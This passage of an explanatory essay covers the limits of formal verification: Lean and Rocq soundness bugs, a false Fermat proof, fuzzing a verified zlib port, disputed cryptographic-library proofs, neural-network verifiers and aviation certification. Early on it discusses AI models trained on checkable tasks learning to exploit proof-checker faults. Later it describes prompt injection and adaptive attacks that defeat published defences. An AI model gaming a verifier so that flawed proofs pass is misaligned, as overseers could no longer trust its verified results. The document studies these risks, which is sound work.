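The false proofs described here came from people and models that were looking for weaknesses. Someone trying to write a correct proof about a table index is very unlikely to put an invalid expression in a phantom parameter, so a kernel fault is a much smaller worry for them than a badly chosen specification. After a kernel fault is fixed, anyone can also recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel.

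When a model gets thousands of attempts at a proof, one of them may exploit a fault in the proof checker's kernel. Training that rewards a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for finding such a fault.

For proofs that may be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend comparator. The user puts the theorem's statement in a trusted file. According to the Lean manual, comparator then builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through the kernel and checks that the proved statement matches the trusted one. This protects against metaprograms that tamper with Lean if the sandbox holds, but it still relies on the kernel. The Lean 4.33.0 release notes (2026) list six fixes for actual or possible soundness faults. Two of these faults, including #14576, could let a false proof past comparator unless the user also ran another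 checker.

Experts might still notice that something is wrong. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a $256 bet between its two authors on whether, within a year, an AI-written proof will pass comparator despite a flaw that experienced Lean programmers take at least 48 hours to discover. The flaw could be a misstated theorem or a fault in Lean.

Max, who is betting that this will happen, argues that models trained on checkable tasks regularly learn to cheat, and that Lean is the obvious place to train them. Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more soundness bugs but is betting that exploits will be easy to spot. Kumar's proof supports Thomas's view, because Lean reports an error if someone writes out the proof's malformed definition as ordinary source code and gives it back to Lean. But Thomas admits that a small exploit inside a very large proof is "a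 completely different story", and models now write proofs of millions of lines.

Rocq, the checker used for Anthropic's library proofs, has had soundness faults too. To avoid paradoxes like the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, Rocq sorts types into levels called *universes* and requires some types to be at a higher level than others. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) describes a fault that makes Rocq stop enforcing one of these requirements, which allows a proof of a contradiction. No fix existed when OSV published the entry.

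Reviewers often use Rocq to list the assumptions behind a theorem, so they can check for unproved claims. This fault escapes that check because Rocq lists no assumptions for the false proof. The fault gives no particular reason to doubt Anthropic's proofs, but it makes an empty list of assumptions weaker evidence than it appears to be.

### A compiler that disagreed with the logic

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean displayed two blue check marks beside it, the usual sign that its kernel has accepted a proof.

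Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how the proof exploited a mismatch between the logical definition of a Lean function and its compiled version. The function extracts part of a text. Given a request for one byte at an impossibly distant position, the logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. The proof used both results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's theorem from that contradiction.

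The kernel worked correctly here, but one of the axioms (statements accepted without proof) was false. Running a long calculation step by step in the kernel can be slow, so Lean has a command, `native_decide`, which compiles the calculation, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. This puts the compiler in the trusted base. According to the Lean manual, the check marks show that a theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports.

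Unlike the false Rocq proof, this one is easy to detect, because Lean's list of axioms for the theorem includes the one that `native_decide` added. The Lean team fixed the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and the disagreement within five days.

Any proof about source code also depends on the compiler once people run the compiled program. No command reports this dependence, and it won't appear in any list of axioms.

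### Fuzzing a verified program

The lean-zip experiment tested what happens when someone attacks such a compiled program. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression library in Lean, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back exactly the original. This theorem would also hold if compression left the data unchanged, but other proofs cover the compression format itself.

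*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes the attack. The blogger removed the theorems, specifications and documentation so that signs of verification wouldn't lead Claude, the attacking model, to stop early. The attacked version also left out lean-zip's optional links to the original C library, so any bug would be in Lean code or in the software that runs it.

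Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They covered compression and five ways of unpacking files. Claude also built versions with extra memory checks, used two static analysers and wrote 48 test files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 fuzzing runs, the search found four inputs that crashed the program, and these led to two bugs:

| Part of the software | What the search found |
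| --- | --- |
| Verified compression and decompression code | No memory errors |
| Archive parser, which had no proofs | A crash when a file claims an enormous size |
| Lean's runtime | A buffer overflow |

The overflow was in the function that reserves memory for byte arrays. For an array of n bytes, it reserves n + 24 bytes, because it needs room for its own records. The sum has to fit in 64 bits, so if n is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the largest possible value, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the program copies the contents of a file into them as though there were room for n. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could trigger this. The fault affected every version of Lean up to that time, so it put at risk many programs that had nothing to do with compression.

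The parser crash was simpler. The program read the content size stated in the archive, which could be several exabytes, and tried to reserve that much memory. The ordinary `unzip` program first checks the stated size against the actual size of the file. Nobody had proved any theorem about lean-zip's parser. Even a theorem about its results might not have ruled out this crash, because Lean's logic doesn't account for a computer running out of memory.

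The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the proofs only partly explain it. Lean is a memory-safe language, so ordinary Lean code can't write outside an array. Claude, still unaware of the proofs, credited the language when it called the program "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". An unverified version in another memory-safe language might have done as well on this test. The tools also checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so for the claim that decompression returns the right data, the theorem is much better evidence than the fuzzing.

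An earlier comparison isolates the effect of proofs better. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith is a tool that generates random C programs to test compilers. *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* recounts that in 2011 Yang and colleagues used Csmith on CompCert and found bugs in its front end, which had no proof, but none in its verified optimisation stages. Each test program that got through the front end went on to the verified stages, so these were tested many times too. Optimisation is also a hard part of a compiler to get right, which makes the lack of bugs found there more striking.

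### Thirteen faults in two cryptographic libraries

The *verification boundary* separates the code that the proofs cover from the code taken on trust. For lean-zip, it ran between the compression code and the parser. The most detailed dispute about such a boundary concerns libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the Paris company Cryspen. Projects at Google and Signal use them.

Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) presented thirteen vulnerabilities in these libraries that formal verification had missed. Nine were in code without proofs. In one, versions of the code for different processors ordered bytes differently, which caused real decryption failures in Signal. In another, a 32-bit counter in hpke-rs returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and the library then reused numbers that must never repeat. With a common encryption method, this reuse lets an attacker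 forge messages.

A third was in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures, a new kind of digital signature designed to resist quantum computers. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, certain numbers in a signature must be below 130,994. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026), libcrux had doubled a constant, so it used a limit of 262,066. The signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. A dishonest signer could produce signatures that libcrux accepts and correct software rejects.

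The other four faults were in the specifications and proofs. One concerns ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, which compresses numbers and later restores them approximately. To restore a number x that was compressed to d bits, the program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2<sup>d</sup> and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing, then drop the fraction. With d = 4 the divisor is 16, so x = 1 should give (3,329 + 8)/16, or 208. The specification added 1,664, the right amount for compression, and gave 312. For x = 0 it gave 104 instead of 0.

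Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* identifies two more faults in ML-KEM. The specification of encryption left out a conversion, so it added two quantities in different representations. A lemma (an intermediate step in a proof) stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, all fit in a single bit. The last of the four faults was in ML-DSA, where an Intel multiplication instruction was described as multiplying x by itself instead of by y.

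The four faults were in the evidence for the code, and as far as these reports show, none made the running program compute a wrong result. The ML-KEM code rounded correctly and did the missing conversion, and Intel's processors multiply x by y regardless of the description.

Nobody had proved that the code, which gives 208, agrees with the specification, which requires 312. F\*, the proof system that Cryspen used, lets developers *admit* a statement, which means accepting it without a proof. This is useful while a proof is unfinished, but Cryspen's build settings admitted whole modules by default, including the one that was meant to connect the encryption code to its specification. The settings also skipped a list of slow modules, which included the one with the false lemma. Cryspen's status table nevertheless marked these modules "yes" for correctness.

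Symbolic Software writes that even complete proofs would have shown only that the code matched the wrong definition. That seems incorrect in the case of the rounding fault, because a working checker can't accept a proof that 208 equals 312. A full check of the proofs would have failed and exposed the wrong constant, and probably the missing conversion and the false lemma too.

The multiplication fault is worse in this respect. The solver had no access to the definition of multiplication and relied instead on properties that the developers had stated without proof. Those properties described correct multiplication, so the proofs that used them may well have reached true conclusions. But the properties contradicted the definition, and re-running the proofs would never have revealed the contradiction.

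### Translating Rust into the language of the proofs

libcrux's newer algorithms also depend on translation. Cryspen writes them in Rust, and a tool called hax translates them into F\*, where the proofs take place. If the translation changes what the code does, a valid proof in F\* may not hold for the Rust program.

In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) looked for such gaps by examining the 35 stages of the translation and constructing five examples based on cryptographic standards. In each, the Rust code compiles, passes its tests and goes through hax without warnings, yet has a security flaw. In some, the F\* version behaves differently from the Rust, while in others the translation is faithful but can't express the property that matters.

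Kobeissi built these examples on purpose, so they show that hax can hide a flaw, not that it has hidden one in libcrux. One can also ask whether Andrews and Zhang's Lean copies of Python functions hide flaws in the originals.

### How Cryspen described its code

Cryspen's main reply was *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), by its chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan. He argues that verified libraries do have bugs, but that these turn up mostly in the unverified parts. The best evidence comes from HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated about 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from verified sources and added 1,800 lines of unverified C. Over nine years, they twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, although it is only a little over 1% of the code.

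The pattern Bhargavan describes matches CompCert and lean-zip, and nine of Kobeissi's thirteen faults fit it. This pattern is good evidence that finished proofs remove errors from the code they cover, although Bhargavan gives no exact counts and relies on a developer's memory of a project rather than a controlled study.

Before Symbolic Software published the four faults in specifications and proofs, Bhargavan also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". If "code" means the program that runs, the statement has held up reasonably well, since the four faults didn't affect that program. But code isn't verified if nobody has checked its proofs. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen required all the code to be re-verified before it accepted any change, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no setting that ever switched on the checks for slow modules.

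The short descriptions were further from the facts than Bhargavan's long one. Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.3* carries the subtitle "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library", which would lead a reader to expect proofs for close to 100% of the code. Symbolic Software (2026) objects to an advertised "highest level of assurance". For ML-DSA, the build settings listed 27 modules for verification, mostly arithmetic and encoding, but not the top-level code for creating keys, signing and checking signatures. For ML-KEM, the flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which takes Kobeissi's side, reports that only 58.4% of the deployed code had checked proofs.

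Kobeissi isn't a neutral judge either. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, sells security audits and in May 2026 released a competitor to hpke-rs. Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* quotes a critic who thought Kobeissi's conduct in the dispute was neither proportionate nor in good faith. But the main findings don't depend on anyone's good faith. The code is public, anyone can repeat the calculation with 208 and 312, and in March Cryspen fixed the two faults in the ML-DSA signature checks and credited the discoverer.

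Amazon's cryptographic library includes a version of ML-KEM with proofs about both its C and assembly code, according to *AWS-LC Deploying Formally Verified PQ Crypto at Scale* (Kostic, 2026). Kobeissi found the same types of gap there as in libcrux but thought that Amazon managed them better. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary of the comparison, *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, Amazon states that its proofs cover only parts of the library, runs them automatically after every change, and keeps a machine-readable record of what it has proved for which processor.

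Outsiders can check much of this without being experts in proof systems. Kobeissi's paper proposes an audit in four steps, which needs only a text editor and command-line tools:

1. Find the code that the proofs leave out, including modules that the build settings admit.
2. Compare the specification with the published standard, especially constants, conversions and limits.
3. Confirm that the checker actually runs the proofs.
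4. Compare the public description of the library with the build settings.

The second step requires some knowledge of cryptography and would have caught the wrong rounding constant. The third and fourth would have shown that modules marked "yes" had unchecked proofs. None of the steps would find a fault in the checker's kernel, the compiler or the processor, so a careful user would still want a second checker and ordinary tests of the finished program.

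## When the program is a neural network

A trained neural network is also a program. It multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called *parameters*, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this many times. But it has no line like the one that limits n to 10. A training procedure sets the parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them why the network labels one photo a cat and another a dog.

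For image classifiers, the usual specification is *local robustness*, which means that no change to a given image within a stated size alters the label. It matters because changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel an image. Researchers call such altered images *adversarial examples*. Let x₀ be an image, and let m(x) be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The network is robust at x₀ for size ε if

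m(x) > 0 for every image x whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε.

A *robustness certificate* is a proof that no allowed change to a given input will change the network's classification. An attack-based test searches for a change that does. If it finds none, this shows only that the attacks it tried failed.

### Interval bounds through two neurons

Here is a network with two inputs, a and b, and two neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with 0.

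```
p := max(0, 2a + b)
q := max(0, a + b)
score := p - q
```

The network outputs "yes" if the score is positive. For a = 1 and b = 1, p is 3, q is 2 and the score is 1. We can use the same interval analysis as for the table program to check whether a small change to the inputs could change the output. If each input can change by up to 0.1, both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Then p is between 2.7 and 3.3, q is between 1.8 and 2.2, and the score is at least 2.7 − 2.2 = 0.5.

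| Allowed change | Range of p | Range of q | Computed range of score | True range of score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.9 to 1.1 | Proof |
| 0.3 | 2.1 to 3.9 | 1.4 to 2.6 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.7 to 1.3 | False alarm |
| 1.01 | 0 to 6.03 | 0 to 4.02 | −4.02 to 6.03 | −0.01 to 2.01 | Real error |

The false alarm arises because the analysis treats p and q as unrelated. For the score to be −0.5, a and b would have to be 0.7 in the first neuron and 1.3 in the second.

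One remedy is to cut the range of each input in half and analyse the four combinations separately. The lower bounds on the score are then 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and because all four are positive, robustness is proved. This is called *branch and bound*. Another remedy is to keep the bounds as formulas. As long as both sums are positive, the score is (2a + b) − (a + b), which equals a, so it can't fall below 0.7.

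Splitting gets slow because each further cut can double the number of cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the verification problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. Verifiers for large networks therefore usually stay sound but sometimes give no answer.

In the last row of the table, the error is real. For a = −0.01 and b = 1, p is 0.98 and q is 0.99, so the answer changes. A hundred random changes would have about a 60% chance of missing this error. An attacker can do much better by computing the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each input affects the score. Here the score rises with a and doesn't depend on b, so the attacker lowers a as far as the rules allow and finds the error at once.

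### Defences that had passed earlier attacks

Suppose the developer adds a step that rounds both inputs to the nearest hundredth. A tiny change to the input a then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. The attack fails, even though a = −0.01 is still an allowed input that changes the answer.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defence withstood attackers who knew everything about the network, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradients being missing, random or unusable.

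The attacks that broke these defences were fairly simple. If a defence includes a rounding step, the attacker runs the network unchanged but computes the gradient as if that step weren't there. If a defence changes the input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many such changes. These attacks defeated six of the defences completely and one partially. On their own, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack.

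The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples, and their accuracy under attack was 47% and 15%. For the first, Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted the original paper. That is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks they tried.

### What verifiers can prove now

Since 2020, researchers have compared neural network verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. The results for 2026 are in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each task combines a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result.

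The main track had 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%) using bounds in the form of formulas, together with branch and bound. These are its results on six of the 24 groups of tasks:

| What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
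| Labels small photos (100 categories) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Labels small photos with a transformer, the design behind language models | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Labels large photos | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of the largest network, where some tasks allowed only one pixel to change, but it left unresolved more than a third of the tasks on the tiny transformers.

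The properties also differ in how much they cover. The aircraft network has only five inputs, so a verifier can cover large regions of possible flight situations. A certificate for an image covers only changes to that image, so each new image needs its own certificate.

Making a network more robust can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, which are hardly visible, one network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, which matters because a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust.

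The sentence classifiers are the closest of these to a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Verification checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the numbers for a sentence and its rewordings. A proof doesn't cover the language model or any rewording that falls outside the box. A counterexample may be a point in the box that no real sentence produces.

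### When the verifier is wrong

Neural network verifiers often reason about exact numbers, while the networks themselves run on hardware that rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to turn this difference into false certificates:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that the network is robust at that image.
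2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the network closest to a wrong label.
3. Make random changes of less than a millionth to that image until rounding pushes the network over the edge.

The test covered 32 images from each of two standard collections, each tried with five ways of carrying out the network's arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found an image that the network mislabelled, even though the verifier had certified that none existed.

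Ordinary images with a comfortable margin are much less at risk. A second verifier with looser bounds certified 29 of the 32 original images from one collection, but none of the darkened ones. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, that verifier gave a wrong result too.

Astrée accounts for rounding by adding error terms to its bounds. This is harder for neural networks, because the same network may run on many kinds of hardware that add numbers in different orders. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in use than under analysis. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, including ones that are sound in theory.

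Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs that are hard to notice. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof may be valid, or the other tools may have missed a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for all the competition's transformer tasks, but these later turned out to be unsound. In 2026 a different tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's proofs may be valid, but the competition can't check them because nobody knows the correct answers.

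In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else. Of the 260 errors planted this way, they kept the 206 that strong attacks couldn't find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong.

Three well-known verifiers did so: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same fault because both used a library that miscalculated one way of averaging neighbouring pixels. Two verifiers that agree may therefore share a mistake, as lean4lean and Lean's official kernel did. The library's developers fixed the fault after receiving the test cases.

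The 206 errors also show that attack-based testing can miss errors that certainly exist, even when one of the attacks takes 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points. Zhou and colleagues had trained the networks to hide these errors, so the miss rate on ordinary networks may be much lower.

Some competition entries report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the most extreme ones, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition credited it with 204 verified properties.

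Vibecheck, which came second overall, was built in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 tasks with no incorrect results, but these results only test the verifier and don't prove that it is sound.

A better safeguard is to have verifiers produce proofs that a small program can check, as in proof-carrying code. *TorchLean* (2026) treats outside verifiers as untrusted and uses Lean to check the bounds they supply. The VNN-COMP organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually. Such proofs would catch the averaging fault but would still need an accurate description of how the deployed network rounds.

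### Why a language model has no certificate of safety

The first obstacle to certifying a large language model as safe is the number of possible inputs. Language models read text in pieces called tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of just 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier limited to querying the model would, in the worst case, have to try every input.

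Looking inside the model avoids this but has produced only modest results so far. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds on attention, the step that determines how much each token draws on the others, in early layers of GPT-2. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, far fewer than current models, and bounds on one early layer don't limit the model's final output.

Faster verifiers would still need a formal specification of "behaves safely", and there is no agreed one. A formula about the tokens in a reply can't capture the rule that a model must never help anyone make a poison, because the same paragraph of chemistry may help a student pass an exam or help a poisoner, and a poisoner can split a request into ten questions that each look harmless. It also can't capture whether a reply is deceptive, because that depends on the facts and on what the reader already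 believes.

Narrower rules are easier to make exact. Suppose a model makes payments for a company and must never send more than $1,000 at a time. A few lines of ordinary code between the model and the bank can check every amount, and a proof about those lines holds whatever the model writes. But the check doesn't prevent the model from sending $900 to a fraudster.

For the broader rules, developers mostly rely on *red-teaming*, in which people or other models try to make a model misbehave, and on *capability evaluations*, which test whether it can do something dangerous. Both are searches for a counterexample. If a red team gets the model to explain how to make a poison, that proves the model can break the rule, just as the input 1,000,003 proves that the rare-error variant is wrong. When a search finds nothing, how strongly that suggests the model is safe depends on how good the search was.

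Defences for language models have so far fared similarly to the ICLR defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) describes attacks on 12 defences against malicious prompts. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

An attack may fail only because the attacker was stuck. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The researchers also tried an automated attacker that learns from its own attempts, but it received no signal that would help it improve, much like the gradient attack on the network with rounding. They did not count its failure in the defence's favour, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

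Capability evaluations have the same weakness. A model that fails to break into a test computer has failed only with the prompts, tools and time it was given. Someone with better tools may get the same model to succeed, so "we couldn't get it to do this in two weeks" is a more accurate report than "it can't do this".

Testers can measure how much a red team misses, just as they can with bug finders. A developer could train hidden flaws into copies of a model and count how many the team finds. SoundnessBench applies the same idea to verifiers.

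### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Some researchers want proofs about an AI system's effects instead of relying on searches. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
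- a *verifier*, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee has to be quantitative, but it needn't be absolute. It could be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Suppose an AI controls the drain of a water tank. In the world model, between 0 and 5 litres flow in per minute, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. A verifier might prove that the AI always opens the drain in time. If a burst pipe then delivers 8 litres per minute, the tank may overflow even though the proof is correct.

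The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need very accurate data about the starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same point about biology, putting the knowledge needed for one proposal at "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

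*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* already addresses part of this objection. It says the world model needn't be complete, since the detail required depends on the specification and the use. It also says the model should over-approximate where possible, as a sound verifier does. For example, the tank's designers could assume an inflow of up to 20 litres per minute and install a larger drain. This would protect against a burst pipe but not against a crack in the tank, because over-approximation works only for dangers that somebody has thought to put in the model.

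In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provably safe AI who wrote about it with Ben Goldhaber agreed with most of Dickson's specific points. The supporter drew different conclusions, reasoning that AI will probably bring both much more powerful adversaries and much better mathematical tools. The proofs about Signal's code and 123 libraries support the prediction about tools, but they don't answer Dickson's objection, because we have no exact description of a cell as we do of a processor.

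Other supporters would replace parts of the network with ordinary code. Another FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI*, describes a system that studied a network trained to add numbers, wrote a Python program for the algorithm the network had learned, and proved in Dafny that the algorithm is correct for all numbers. This avoids verifying the network, but it only works for skills that can be written as a program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could program a way to steer a rocket but not the way they recognise their own mother.

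Verifiers have made some progress on small systems. In one group of tasks in VNN-COMP 2026, the property to check is that a simulated drone steered by a neural network is stable. The world model is another small network, trained to imitate the drone's motion. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 80 tasks, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. So all three components of the proposal already work together at this scale. However, the proofs are about the world model, and how closely it matches a real drone has to be measured.

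*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models suited to formal analysis. It cites work in which researchers could measure how far a learned model departs from the original. For a drone, engineers could add that error to the bounds, as Astrée does with rounding error. This works only where they have measured the error, and a drone may meet winds that weren't in its test flights.

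*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that a world model's predictive accuracy alone isn't enough to infer its safety either, because errors can also enter through the system's observations, its memory or the way it carries out a plan. A model of the water tank that is right 99.9% of the time may still be wrong during the minute when the pipe bursts.

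## What certification asks of tools and safety arguments

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its European counterpart, EASA, has to certify it, including its software. The authorities have had to decide which kinds of evidence about a program can replace others, and their rules treat sound verifiers differently from tools that only look for errors.

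The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that airborne software meets the regulations. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* has nearly the same technical content.

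The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on how much harm a failure could do:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No minimum coverage of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | The standard sets no objectives |

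The rare-error variant of the table program shows how much the level can matter. Its faulty line checks two conditions, n > 10 and n ≠ 1000003. At level C, the single input 20 is enough because it makes every statement run. At level B, the inputs 20 and 5 are enough because they make each decision come out both true and false. At level A, testers must also show that the second condition can change the outcome by itself. To do this, they must enter 1000003, the only number that makes that condition false, and this input would trigger the error.

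This works only because the error has its own condition in the code. If the error were an arithmetic overflow, the tests could satisfy the level A rule without triggering it.

### When a proof can replace a test

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, is for developers who want to replace some of their tests with proofs. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, explains that it applies only in that case, so a team that runs a verifier in addition to all the usual tests doesn't need it.

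The supplement accepts only sound methods. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes the definition of a sound analysis as one that "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". AbsInt sells Astrée and benefits from this rule, but the definition matches Meyer's sense of "sound". A bug finder like Coverity doesn't meet the definition, however many bugs it finds, and neither does a language model's verdict.

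Under DO-333, a developer who uses a sound method also has to justify the claim that it is sound, state and justify every assumption of the analysis, and show that the formal statements express the requirements correctly. The last condition addresses vacuous proofs, but people still have to judge whether a statement is correct.

A developer who drops tests also loses the coverage measurements that come with them, and therefore has to show in another way that the proofs cover every requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code does nothing unintended. Suppose a team proves only that the rare-error variant gives the right total whenever n is at most 10. The proof is valid, but it does not reveal the exception for 1,000,003, which is not part of any requirement.

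Aircraft makers have used proofs this way since before DO-333 existed. According to Military Embedded Systems, Airbus proved low-level requirements for the A380 in 2002 instead of running unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) reports that Airbus and Dassault Aviation both found formal verification a cost-effective alternative to testing, though employees of both companies were among its writers. A proof about source code needs extra justification before it can replace tests of the finished program, because a compiler translates the source code into that program. Even then, some tests on the real hardware are necessary.

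### Inserting an error and failing to detect one

A proof in a certification file usually comes from a tool, which may itself be faulty. *Tool qualification* is the procedure by which an authority accepts a tool's output in place of a human check. DO-178C, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, gives its purpose as providing confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces.

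A companion standard, DO-330, sets out what qualification involves at each of five levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. The level depends on the software and on what the tool could do wrong:

| What the tool could do wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
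| Fail to detect an error, when its output also justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The rules are stricter for a tool that can insert an error because one fault in that tool is enough to make a correct design wrong. A tool that can only fail to detect errors does harm only if it misses a mistake somebody has already made.

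Suppose an analyser proves that the table program stays inside its table. If the proof only replaces a reviewer's manual check of the indexes, the third row applies. If the team also uses it to justify skipping tests with extreme inputs, the second row applies, because a fault in the analyser would then weaken both the index check and the testing.

A tool needs no qualification if somebody verifies its output independently. Compilers are the usual example. A compiler can insert an error, so it belongs in the first row, but developers seldom qualify one because they test the machine code it produces.

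Qualification can also extend to the tools used to build a tool. If a proof checker needs TQL-4, the developer has to assess the compiler that built the checker, and may have to qualify that compiler too. TQL-5 doesn't have this requirement. The requirement makes sense for Lean's kernel, for example, because faults in its runtime and arithmetic library could affect which proofs it accepts.

NASA's *DO-330 case studies* include a simulated qualification of the model checker Kind 2. A second NASA project assessed which soundness problems could affect the qualification of three categories of formal tools, then simulated qualification for two tool sets.

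### The rules for cars

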